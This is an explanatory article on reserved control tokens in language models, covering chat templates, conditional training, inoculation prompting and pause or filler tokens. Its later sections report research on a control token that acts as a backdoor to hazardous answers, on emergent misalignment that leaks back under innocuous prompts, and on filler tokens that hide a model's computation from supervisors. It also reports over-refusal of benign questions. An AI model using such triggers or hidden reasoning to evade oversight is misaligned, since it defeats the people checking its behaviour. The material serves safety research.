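# Reserved control tokens for shaping language model behavior

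## What a reserved control token is and how a model reads it

A reserved control token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that a developer has set aside for a function instead of a word. Some control tokens mark the start of a user's message or the end of a reply, and others signal a refusal or a tool call. Chat models depend on them to separate one speaker's text from another's. The network processes control tokens through the same layers and with the same arithmetic as ordinary words like "the". They have an effect only because training has tied them to a behavior or because software around the model reacts when they appear.

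### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on integers. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on the list, the token id. Most tokenizers get their list from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new entry until the list reaches its planned size. Common words end up as one piece, while rarer words are split into several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which splits into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency".

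Control tokens do not come out of this merging. Developers add them by hand, and the tokenizer has to treat each one as a single unit. In the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, for instance, id 128000 marks the beginning of a text. The spelling of such a marker on a screen is only a label for people. If someone types the same characters into a message, the tokenizer may produce the one reserved id, or it may cut the characters into brackets and letters like any other text, depending on how the developer has set it up. The model then receives different numbers, and for the model those are different inputs. (Forged markers, which a later section covers, exploit this gap.)

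A tokenizer may still emit a vocabulary entry after the merges that lead to it are removed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a case in which the tokenizer did this by looking up the whole string directly. The developers then made the slot unreachable and later reused it, at id 144891, as a control token that separates files.

Each id selects one row of a large matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the list of learned numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, each row has 2,880 numbers and the vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). The model's 36 layers then transform the selected rows, and each layer can use information from earlier tokens when it updates a token's numbers.

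What comes out at the last position is another vector, h. A second matrix, the output matrix, also has one row per vocabulary entry. The model multiplies each row w_i with h to get a score, or logit, z_i, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

At every position, the model assigns some probability to every entry in its vocabulary, including control tokens. The serving software picks one entry, appends its id to the sequence and runs the model again.

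### A conversation as the model receives it

A chat template, a fixed format specific to each model, converts the list of messages that users see into the single sequence that the model receives. The table shows a short exchange in harmony, OpenAI's format for gpt-oss. The token ids come from *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide to the format.

| Piece, in order | Kind | Writer |
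|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | reserved id 200006 | serving software |
| The word "user" | ordinary text | serving software |
| Marker before the content | reserved id 200008 | serving software |
| A question: what is 2 + 2? | ordinary text | user |
| Marker that ends the message | reserved id 200007 | serving software |
| Opening marker, then the word "assistant" | 200006, then ordinary text | serving software |
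| Channel marker, then the word "analysis" | 200005, then ordinary text | model |
| Content marker, a line of reasoning, end marker | 200008, ordinary text, 200007 | model |
| Opening marker, then the word "assistant" | 200006, then ordinary text | model |
| Channel marker, then the word "final" | 200005, then ordinary text | model |
| Content marker, then "2 + 2 = 4" | 200008, then ordinary text | model |
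| Marker that ends the whole reply | reserved id 200002 | model |

The words "user" and "assistant" are ordinary vocabulary. They name a speaker only because they appear between two reserved ids, where training has always put a speaker's name. The Qwen models put the role word after a different opening marker and use a different closing one, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows. Even two chat models made from the same base model can use incompatible markers. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers library, compares two such descendants of Mistral-7B and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

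A chat model is a program for continuing a sequence. The opening marker followed by "assistant", shown in the sixth row of the table, makes a reply the likely continuation. Hugging Face notes that if the software leaves this out, the model may continue the user's message instead.

### Who writes a control token, and what responds to it

The last column of the table distinguishes input-side tokens from output-side tokens, and the rest of the subject depends on this distinction. An input-side token is one that the developer or the serving software writes into the model's context, sometimes because a user has picked a setting. An output-side token is one that the model generates. Both kinds can work by changing what the model writes next. An output-side token can also work through a handler, which is software around the model that reacts to the token by stopping generation, deleting text or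 running a tool.

*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that has all of these in one vocabulary. It adds 70 tokens that let a model edit its own context during a long task. Software divides the context into blocks and writes a two-token address before each one. The address consists of a high token and a low token, each from its own set of 32, which gives 1,024 addresses. For example, the 72nd block is number 71 counting from zero, and 71 = 2 × 32 + 7, so its address is high token 2 and low token 7. The remaining six tokens are three operators for dropping, rewriting and appending a block, two delimiters around an edit, and a marker for blocks that the model may not touch.

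To drop a file that it read earlier and no longer needs, the model writes the opening delimiter, the drop operator, the file's address copied from the context, and the closing delimiter. When the turn ends, the handler checks that the address belongs to a live, unlocked block, then deletes the block and removes the edit from the text. On later turns, the model sees a shorter context that contains neither the file nor the edit. Of about 73,000 edits that the trained model wrote, 99.1 percent executed as written.

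The refusal token that Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained into Llama 3 8B in *Refusal Tokens* works without a handler. They put a refusal token in front of every training answer that was a refusal and a response token in front of every other answer. After training, the model generates one of the two tokens before it answers, and the rest of the answer tends to match. Jain and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this match, and they used a second model as a judge to count actual refusals. A token that acts only through later text can strongly influence what the model does, but it isn't as reliable as a handler, which executes its instruction every time.

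### Adding a token to a trained model

A new token needs a new row in the input matrix, so that the model can read it, and a new row in the output matrix, so that the model can produce it. Some models, such as the LFM2 models described in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), tie the two matrices together, so one new row is enough. In gpt-oss-120b the matrices are separate, so a new control token would add 2 × 2,880 = 5,760 parameters to the model's 116.8 billion.

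Random values are the crudest way to initialize those numbers. According to *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026), the default in the Transformers library starts from the mean of the existing embeddings, a method from John Hewitt in 2021. In the output matrix, using the plain mean limits the new token's initial probability, which random values do not. If the new row is the average of the V existing rows, its score is the average of their scores. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of that average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so the new token's probability cannot exceed 1/(V + 1). With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, that limit is about one in 200,000, so adding the token barely changes the model's predictions before training.

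Mean initialization has a drawback when a developer adds many tokens at once. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that it puts all of them on a single point, so training has to create every difference between them. For new words, several teams use a better starting point, the average of the embedding rows for the pieces that used to spell the word. *Token Distillation* (2025) goes further and adjusts the new embedding until the model behaves as it did with the old pieces. Control tokens gain less from this because a marker for "delete that block" often has no earlier spelling whose meaning is worth copying, so the model has to learn its function from examples.

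The developer must also choose how much of the model to train on those examples. One option is to freeze the network and train only the new rows. This takes little compute, and with an input-side token it leaves the model's behavior unchanged whenever the token is absent. But a new input row can only steer the frozen network toward something it can already produce, and a new output row can only use information that one multiplication can extract from the final vector h. The other option is to train all the weights. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) did this after extending a model's vocabulary for e-commerce, and Deng and colleagues did it for three passes over their data. The layers can then learn new responses to the token, though the model's behavior without the token may also change.

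### How training attaches a behavior

Three kinds of training recur in the literature. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example prompts and answers, raising the probability of each token in the answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse answer toward the better one. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

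Developers usually introduce control tokens through supervised fine-tuning. In early trials with DPO, Jain and colleagues found that they still needed the supervised stage to get the refusal behavior they wanted. Reinforcement learning is difficult because a token that starts with a 1 in 200,000 chance of being generated will hardly ever appear in the model's own answers, so there are few opportunities to reward it.

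Fine-tuning data contain text that the model should read but not learn to write, such as the user's question. Loss masking deals with this. The training loss is a sum over positions,

L = −Σ_i m_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

and the developer sets m_i to 1 where the model should learn to produce token x_i and to 0 where it should not. A masked token still counts as context for everything after it. Its input embedding therefore keeps learning, through the errors at later, unmasked positions.

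Developers should apply the training loss to a control token where the model has to write it and mask the token where the serving software writes it. Roitman advises masking role markers and separators, on the grounds that the model should not learn to predict formatting. That suits markers the software always writes, but masking all control tokens would be a mistake. The model has to generate refusal tokens and end-of-reply tokens, so they need the loss. Roitman also warns that a model that cannot emit its end token produces answers without limit. In the harmony format, the software writes the opening marker before the first part of a reply and the model writes the same marker before the second, so only the second occurrence needs the loss. Deng and colleagues apply the loss to everything the model writes, including edits, but not to the rendered context, where the same address tokens appear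 as input.

### Turning a token up or down without retraining

An output-side token has its own probability, so an operator can intervene on that one number at run time. Suppose that at the first position of a reply, the refusal token has a score of 1.0, the response token 2.0 and one ordinary word −1.0, while all other entries score too low to matter. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035. Without intervention, the model would usually answer the question.

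A system can use a threshold instead of a random draw, emitting the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a chosen value T. With a probability of 0.259, the model refuses if T = 0.2 but not if T = 0.5. Jain and colleagues controlled their model mainly this way, so a single trained model could serve operators who wanted different refusal rates.

A logit bias adds a constant to the token's score before the softmax. Adding 1.5 raises the refusal token's score from 1.0 to 2.5 and its exponential from 2.72 to 12.18. The exponentials now sum to 19.94, so the token's probability rises to 0.611. Subtracting 5 instead lowers the probability to about 0.002. In general, a bias of b multiplies the token's odds by exp(b).

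Adding a bias of 1.5 and refusing whenever the resulting probability exceeds one half gives the same decisions as using no bias and a threshold of 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or about 0.18. If the software samples at random instead, the bias changes how often the token appears, while the threshold still gives the same decision every time for the same prompt. Neither method improves the model's ability to tell one prompt from another.

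### Politeness tags and control codes

The idea is older than chat models. German has both a familiar and a polite word for "you", so a system translating the English "you" has to guess which to use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose. They used rules to label the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, and added a tag for polite or informal address to the end of the English sentence. They tagged only a random half of the labelled sentences, so that the system would still work without a tag. They also gave neutral sentences a random tag at the same rate, which taught the system to ignore the tag when it was irrelevant.

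On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the system produced 351 polite translations without a tag. With the polite tag, it produced 1,728 polite translations, 208 neutral ones and 64 informal ones. Some of the failures were understandable. For example, "You foolish boy" stayed informal under either tag because its wording had more influence than the tag.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the method to general text in *CTRL*. At Salesforce, they trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, starting each training sequence with a code for its source. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c. Prompted with "A knife", it wrote a frightening scene under the code Horror and a satisfied customer's comment, with a rating, under the code Reviews. Many of the codes were readable words and some were whole web addresses, so they were more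 like plain-text labels than reserved ids in the sense used here.

In both systems, a person supplied the signal and the model followed it. Jain and colleagues, who name both systems as forerunners, instead had the model predict the token, which lets an operator measure and adjust the token's probability.

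## Labelling training data with a token to make a behavior conditional

The codes in CTRL recorded where a text came from. A label can also record whether the model should imitate the text. In conditional training, each example has a context x, a continuation y and a label token c, and training raises p(y | x, c), the probability of the continuation given the context and the label. At run time the developer chooses which label to supply, or supplies none.

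Suppose that one reply in ten in a dataset is abusive, whatever the context. Without labels, the model learns the mixture

p(y | x) = 0.9 p(y | x, good) + 0.1 p(y | x, bad)

and writes something abusive about a tenth of the time. With labels, it learns the two distributions separately, and software that always supplies the good label draws only on the first. Deleting the abusive replies would also remove the abuse, but the model would lose whatever else those replies could teach it, including how to recognize abuse.

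### Good and bad text in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. They had three separate goals: less offensive text, less personal information, and Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. For each goal, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. They put a good token before each segment that scored at or above a threshold and a bad token before the rest. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

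After ordinary pretraining, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is offensive. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. Filtering out the bad documents also worked well, and worked better than conditional training on code style, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Labelling early helped, as the personal-information score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with the best method that used feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in roughly the last tenth.

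Korbak and colleagues did not mask the labels from the loss, so their models learned to generate them. A model could therefore have produced the bad token partway through a text and continued with the kind of text that token labels. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, describes preventing this by setting the bad token's probability to zero during generation. It also describes adding the two tokens to an existing model by mean initialization, with a little random noise so that their initial values differ.

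The protection was partial. Korbak and colleagues had a second language model spend ten rounds searching for prompts that provoked bad text. Their models were much more robust than ordinary ones, but the scores for bad text kept rising without a clear plateau. The researchers also point to an early follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, which got good toxicity results with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

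### Inoculation prompting

More recent methods reverse this arrangement by attaching a condition only to the unwanted behavior and then deploying the model without any condition. In October 2025, two groups published versions with the condition written in ordinary language, and both called the method inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Fine-tuning on these answers normally teaches a model both habits. They then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left it out at test time. The resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

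Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. If the instruction raises the probability p of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that word, −log p, falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training on it changes the model little. The capitals remain surprising, so the model learns to use them even without the instruction.

So far, this kind of labelling has mainly been used against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced this effect in three datasets. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut the rate of emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent in three base models.

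The method's effectiveness depends on the prompt's wording, however. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts which drew out the bad behavior more strongly before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth case, no prompt drew out the behavior. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one prompt made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model refuses. Suppressing the bad behavior may also not be enough. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely got models to correct a user's false claim.

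A reserved token would avoid the dependence on wording, but a new token means nothing to the model, so it needs a meaning before it can serve as an inoculation prompt. When Tan and colleagues used a meaningless trigger string as the inoculation prompt, it didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Token Inoculation

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) give a token its meaning by marking text with it. Their method, Token Inoculation, is for fields where hazardous and useful knowledge overlap so much that a model trained to refuse hazardous questions tends to refuse harmless ones too.

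Training starts from a finished chat model and has two stages. The first is continued pretraining on 15,000 documents, a third of them from the hazardous field. A program scores each sentence in that third by how much closer it is to sentences about laboratory methods than to sentences about clinical medicine and epidemiology. It puts the inoculation token before every sentence that scores above a threshold. In the main experiment, 40.5 percent of the sentences in that third get the token. Loss masking keeps the model from learning to write the token.

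The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, with the inoculation token placed directly before each answer. The training data also repeats 500 of these questions without the token, paired with refusals, and includes 7,089 ordinary examples to preserve the model's general skills. For the repeated questions, only the token determines whether the model is trained to answer or refuse. In normal use, the software never supplies the token.

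The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B in percent. Plain refusal training uses the same ordinary examples and refusals but omits the 2,000 hazardous answers. RMU is an unlearning method that alters the weights so the model can no longer produce the hazardous material. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the scores here are averages over three of its parts.

| Model | Hazardous benchmark, accuracy | MMLU, accuracy | Open-ended hazardous questions, refused | Open-ended neighboring questions, refused | Open-ended neighboring questions, correct |
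|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

Token Inoculation cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 79.2 to 17.9 percent and lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points. Plain refusal training suppressed hazardous answers almost completely, but its MMLU score fell to 47.9. Its three training runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.353 on a combined safety and utility score between 0 and 1, compared with 0.031 for Token Inoculation. Its averages therefore don't describe a typical run very well.

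On open-ended questions, the model trained with Token Inoculation still refused 30.1 percent of the benign questions from a neighboring field, while the original model refused none. Accuracy fell by less, from 34.3 to 29.5 percent, because the original model already got most of these questions wrong. But refusing nearly a third of legitimate questions is a serious problem for users.

RMU, by contrast, rarely refused hazardous questions and mostly answered them incorrectly, but a wrong answer can still contain dangerous detail. At least one of three judge models flagged such detail in 13.8 percent of RMU's responses, 6.9 percent of Token Inoculation's and 3.5 percent of those from plain refusal training.

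Why should training on hazardous answers make refusals more precise? Lee and colleagues think the model learns to refuse according to the answer it would otherwise give, and they tested this by making some of the trained answers wrong. Starting from one checkpoint, they set the share of correct answers at five levels from 30 to 100 percent, with five runs at each. They measured selectivity as

1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions),

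which is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. With the open-ended figures in the table, Token Inoculation scores 0.66 and plain refusal training 0.49.

Runs with higher hazardous accuracy when the token was present tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This gives the explanation only moderate support, because the correlation uses each run's resulting accuracy, which can vary for reasons other than the share of correct answers the experimenters set. They also dropped one run because its refusal rates fell outside limits they had set. In a version with longer written answers, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with the resulting accuracy and 0.52 with the set share of correct answers.

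The marks in the first stage also matter, because without them accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9 percent. Marking too few sentences left the model able to answer more hazardous questions, and marking too many reduced its accuracy in the neighboring field.

### Is the token a backdoor?

The inoculation token works as a backdoor, a trigger that switches on behavior a model does not otherwise show. When the serving software writes the token at the start of the reply, Qwen2.5-14B answers 80.4 percent of the hazardous questions correctly and refuses none, performing slightly better than the original model.

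Lee and colleagues reply that the public can't use the trigger. They assume the provider keeps the weights and controls the tokenizer, so a caller can send text and read the output but can't write into the start of the model's reply. They also tested a caller who types the token into the question. When the tokenizer converted it to the reserved id, the refusal rate on hazardous questions rose from 86.3 to 88.8 percent. When the tokenizer split the characters into five ordinary pieces, the rate rose to 97.3 percent.

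The typed characters also make the model refuse harmless questions. With the five ordinary pieces in the prompt, refusals in the neighboring field rose from 25.3 to 77.7 percent. Putting the reserved id in the question made Llama 3.1-8B refuse 99.2 percent of general-knowledge questions. Someone could probably stop that model from answering questions about a document by hiding the token in it.

The reply does not cover released or stolen weights, which Lee and colleagues place outside their threat model. Whoever runs the model can insert any token id at any position. More safety training may not stop the token from working either. After an extra round of refusal training on adversarial prompts, the model answered 1.3 percent of open-ended hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6 percent with it. A plain refusal model given the same extra training answered only 0.5 percent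 correctly with the token. A provider might find the token useful for serving vetted researchers, but in an open-weight release it would spare an attacker the work of retraining the model.

### Leakage without the condition

Control over the token matters less if something else can set off the behavior, as happened with inoculation prompting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models then misbehaved under harmless system prompts, such as one describing the assistant as maximally truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model.

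In another of their experiments, the training data taught the model to take on the persona of Hitler, and the inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time, while most of the inoculated models almost never did. With the inoculation prompt, they nearly always did. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying brought the persona back in up to 90 percent of replies in some training runs and in no replies in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the persona.

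Leakage was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what the prompts that bring back a trained behavior have in common. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time by default and 48.1 percent under the training prompt. For each test prompt, they compared the model's internal vector just before the reply with the average vector from training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned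 answers, while similarity between the texts of the prompts reached 0.67. In a second experiment, on capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. The results are correlational, but they suggest that a behavior trained to appear under one prompt can also appear under any prompt that puts the model in a similar internal state, even if the wording is very different. If so, other prompts could trigger a behavior tied to a reserved token, even though the token's id is unique.

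O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this with a reserved token. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that may misbehave in a "quarantine" context, marked by a new token, but behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model not trained on the documents. But putting the words "in quarantine mode" in the system prompt raised the rate to 0.51, even without the reserved token. With "sandbox" and "simulation", the rates were 0.38 and 0.43. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the rate was 0.00 for all these prompts.

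The token also had no overall advantage over an ordinary inoculation prompt, which suppressed harmful advice better and did about as well on broader misalignment. The same recipe did not work on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one.

Some of what looks like inoculation may happen because the model ties what it learns, sometimes including wanted traits, to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found in several setups that a fixed but irrelevant prompt during training could also suppress traits once the prompt was removed. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. A reserved token is also a fixed pattern, so it may have the same effect. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, documents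 in which the token made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge still lowered misalignment somewhat, though less than documents about unsafe behavior.

One way to reduce leakage is to show the model what to do when the condition is absent. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated the 5 percent of training examples that were free of the unwanted trait until they made up a quarter of training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Leakage fell in all six of their setups, and the models kept more of the wanted behavior. Leakage increased substantially, however, when examples with the trait were mixed in among the clean ones.

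Token Inoculation already includes a contrast of this kind, because the model learns to refuse, without the token, some of the questions that it answers after the token. However, Lee and colleagues' serving tests varied only the token, so they do not show whether a system prompt that resembles the marked text would also make the model answer those questions.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried to narrow the trigger by adding a password to the inoculation prompt and training on clean examples in which the password was wrong or missing. The unwanted trait was strongest when the prompt included the correct password, and much weaker with even the most effective wrong or altered password. A provider could delete the password from unauthorized users' requests, but this safeguard again requires control of the serving software.

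## Pause tokens and tokens that switch reasoning on or off

A pause token gives a model more computation before it answers. The token contains no information about the question, and the software discards the model's predictions while the model is still reading pause tokens.

Pause tokens help because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes one vector per token in each layer. After a prompt of K tokens, the model has K vectors per layer to use when it predicts the first word of its answer. Appending M pause tokens raises this to K + M. The added vectors can combine information from the whole prompt, and the model can then use them to produce its answer.

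The network processes all the pauses in parallel, so they add no sequential steps. Any path from the question to the first word of the answer still passes through the network's L layers. When a model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, each word it generates becomes input to the first layer, so M words allow roughly M × L sequential steps.

### Training a model to use pauses

In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. They inserted copies of a single pause token into each 2,048-token sequence, adding a tenth of its length, and then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens. They chose random positions for the pauses because raw text doesn't mark where an answer begins. They excluded predictions of the pause tokens from the loss.

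During fine-tuning, 10 or 50 pause tokens followed every question, and the loss applied only to the answer. At run time, the software appends the same number of pause tokens and ignores the model's output until the last one, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger model, using the better of the two pause counts wherever fine-tuning included pauses.

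| Task | No pauses | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recall of facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recall of facts) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
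| GSM8K (school math) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of nine tasks, but the gains were large only on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between fine-tuning runs, and picking the better of two pause counts makes the method look slightly better than it is. The SQuAD gain disappeared in the smaller model.

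Adding pauses only in fine-tuning would let people use an existing model without pretraining it again, but it gave small gains on some tasks and losses on others. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model toward quick computation. Pausing in pretraining alone did little for most tasks, so most of the benefit must come from the extra positions at run time. A model trained with pauses still beat the baseline with half the pauses it was fine-tuned on, but its performance fell sharply with none.

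### Dots instead of reasoning

A model can also use ordinary text as padding. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replace the chain of thought with a row of dots, which they call filler tokens. They designed a task, 3SUM, to suit parallel computation. The model sees a list of digit tuples and must decide whether any three sum to zero in every place, modulo 10. For example, (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3) qualify because their sum is (10,10).

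Twelve tuples contain 220 triples but only 66 pairs. In one layer, the model can use each dot to add up one pair, and in the next it can check whether a third tuple completes the sum. On lists of twelve three-digit tuples, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters got 100 percent right with dots. Without them it got 66 percent right, which is close to guessing.

To learn this, the model relied on written-out pair sums, which replaced the dots in half of its training examples. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy was the same as without dots. Training on chains of thought in which each step depended on an earlier result also failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. Human reasoning usually has that serial form, so it was unclear whether a model could learn to use dots from ordinary text.

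### What pauses add in theory

Several proofs make the argument about parallel work precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a given number of their inputs are 1.

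London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, study transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits and use vectors whose length grows with log n, where n is the input length. With polynomially many pauses, these transformers compute exactly AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Without pauses they compute strictly less, because n positions can only match circuits up to a certain size and some AC⁰ problems need larger ones. To reproduce a circuit, London and Kanade construct a transformer in which each pause stands for one gate or one wire. One layer copies gate values onto wires and the next combines the wires at each gate, so two transformer layers reproduce one circuit layer.

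This strict gap holds when the weights can differ freely for every input length n. If a single efficient procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pauses. If the number of bits of precision grows with log n, transformers with pauses can compute exactly the functions in TC⁰, but nobody has proved that transformers without pauses can't compute all of them too.

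Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also arrive at TC⁰, for an idealized attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold when several of these modeling choices change. But the type of attention can matter. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) assumes that each attention head reads only one position. To decide whether a string of n bits has an odd number of ones (parity), such a model would need more pause tokens than any polynomial in n, while a written chain of thought needs only about n tokens. Parity is in TC⁰, so a polynomial number of pause tokens is enough under the other assumptions.

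Pause tokens cannot replace long serial reasoning. Even with polynomially many pauses, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes problems such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

The proofs are also about what some set of weights could compute, and training may never find those weights. London and Kanade trained two-layer models on parity, and none did better than chance until training included labels for intermediate results. With the labels, the model without pauses had fallen to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits, while the model with pauses still worked on much longer strings. But the two models received different labels, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference.

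### Filler in frontier models

Filler tokens did not help commercial models from 2023, but they help many later ones. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer math problems immediately, with no written reasoning, after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2 to 51.0 percent on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Dots, lorem ipsum and five copies of the problem all worked about as well as counting.

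The effect varies widely between models. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 percent but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2 to 31.8 percent. Repeating the problem raised Gemini's accuracy to 68.3 percent, so it could use extra positions, but not the ones filled by counting. GPT-4.1 did not benefit significantly from either method.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. They also tried to train the ability into Qwen3-235B, but neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning produced a benefit that lasted at test time, so it is still unclear how other models acquired it.

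Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, provide evidence that the model computes at the filler tokens, so filler may do more than change how the prompt looks to the model. One task asks for sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. They took 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact, and copied the model's stored internal vectors at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions for the second, and in 13 percent of cases it became the model's answer.

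On chained equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 percent. Greenblatt had found no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model.

Filler tokens are a problem for anyone who supervises a model by reading its output, because a row of pauses or dots looks the same whatever the model computed there. A chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading, but it gives the supervisor some text to check. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler let Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main task.

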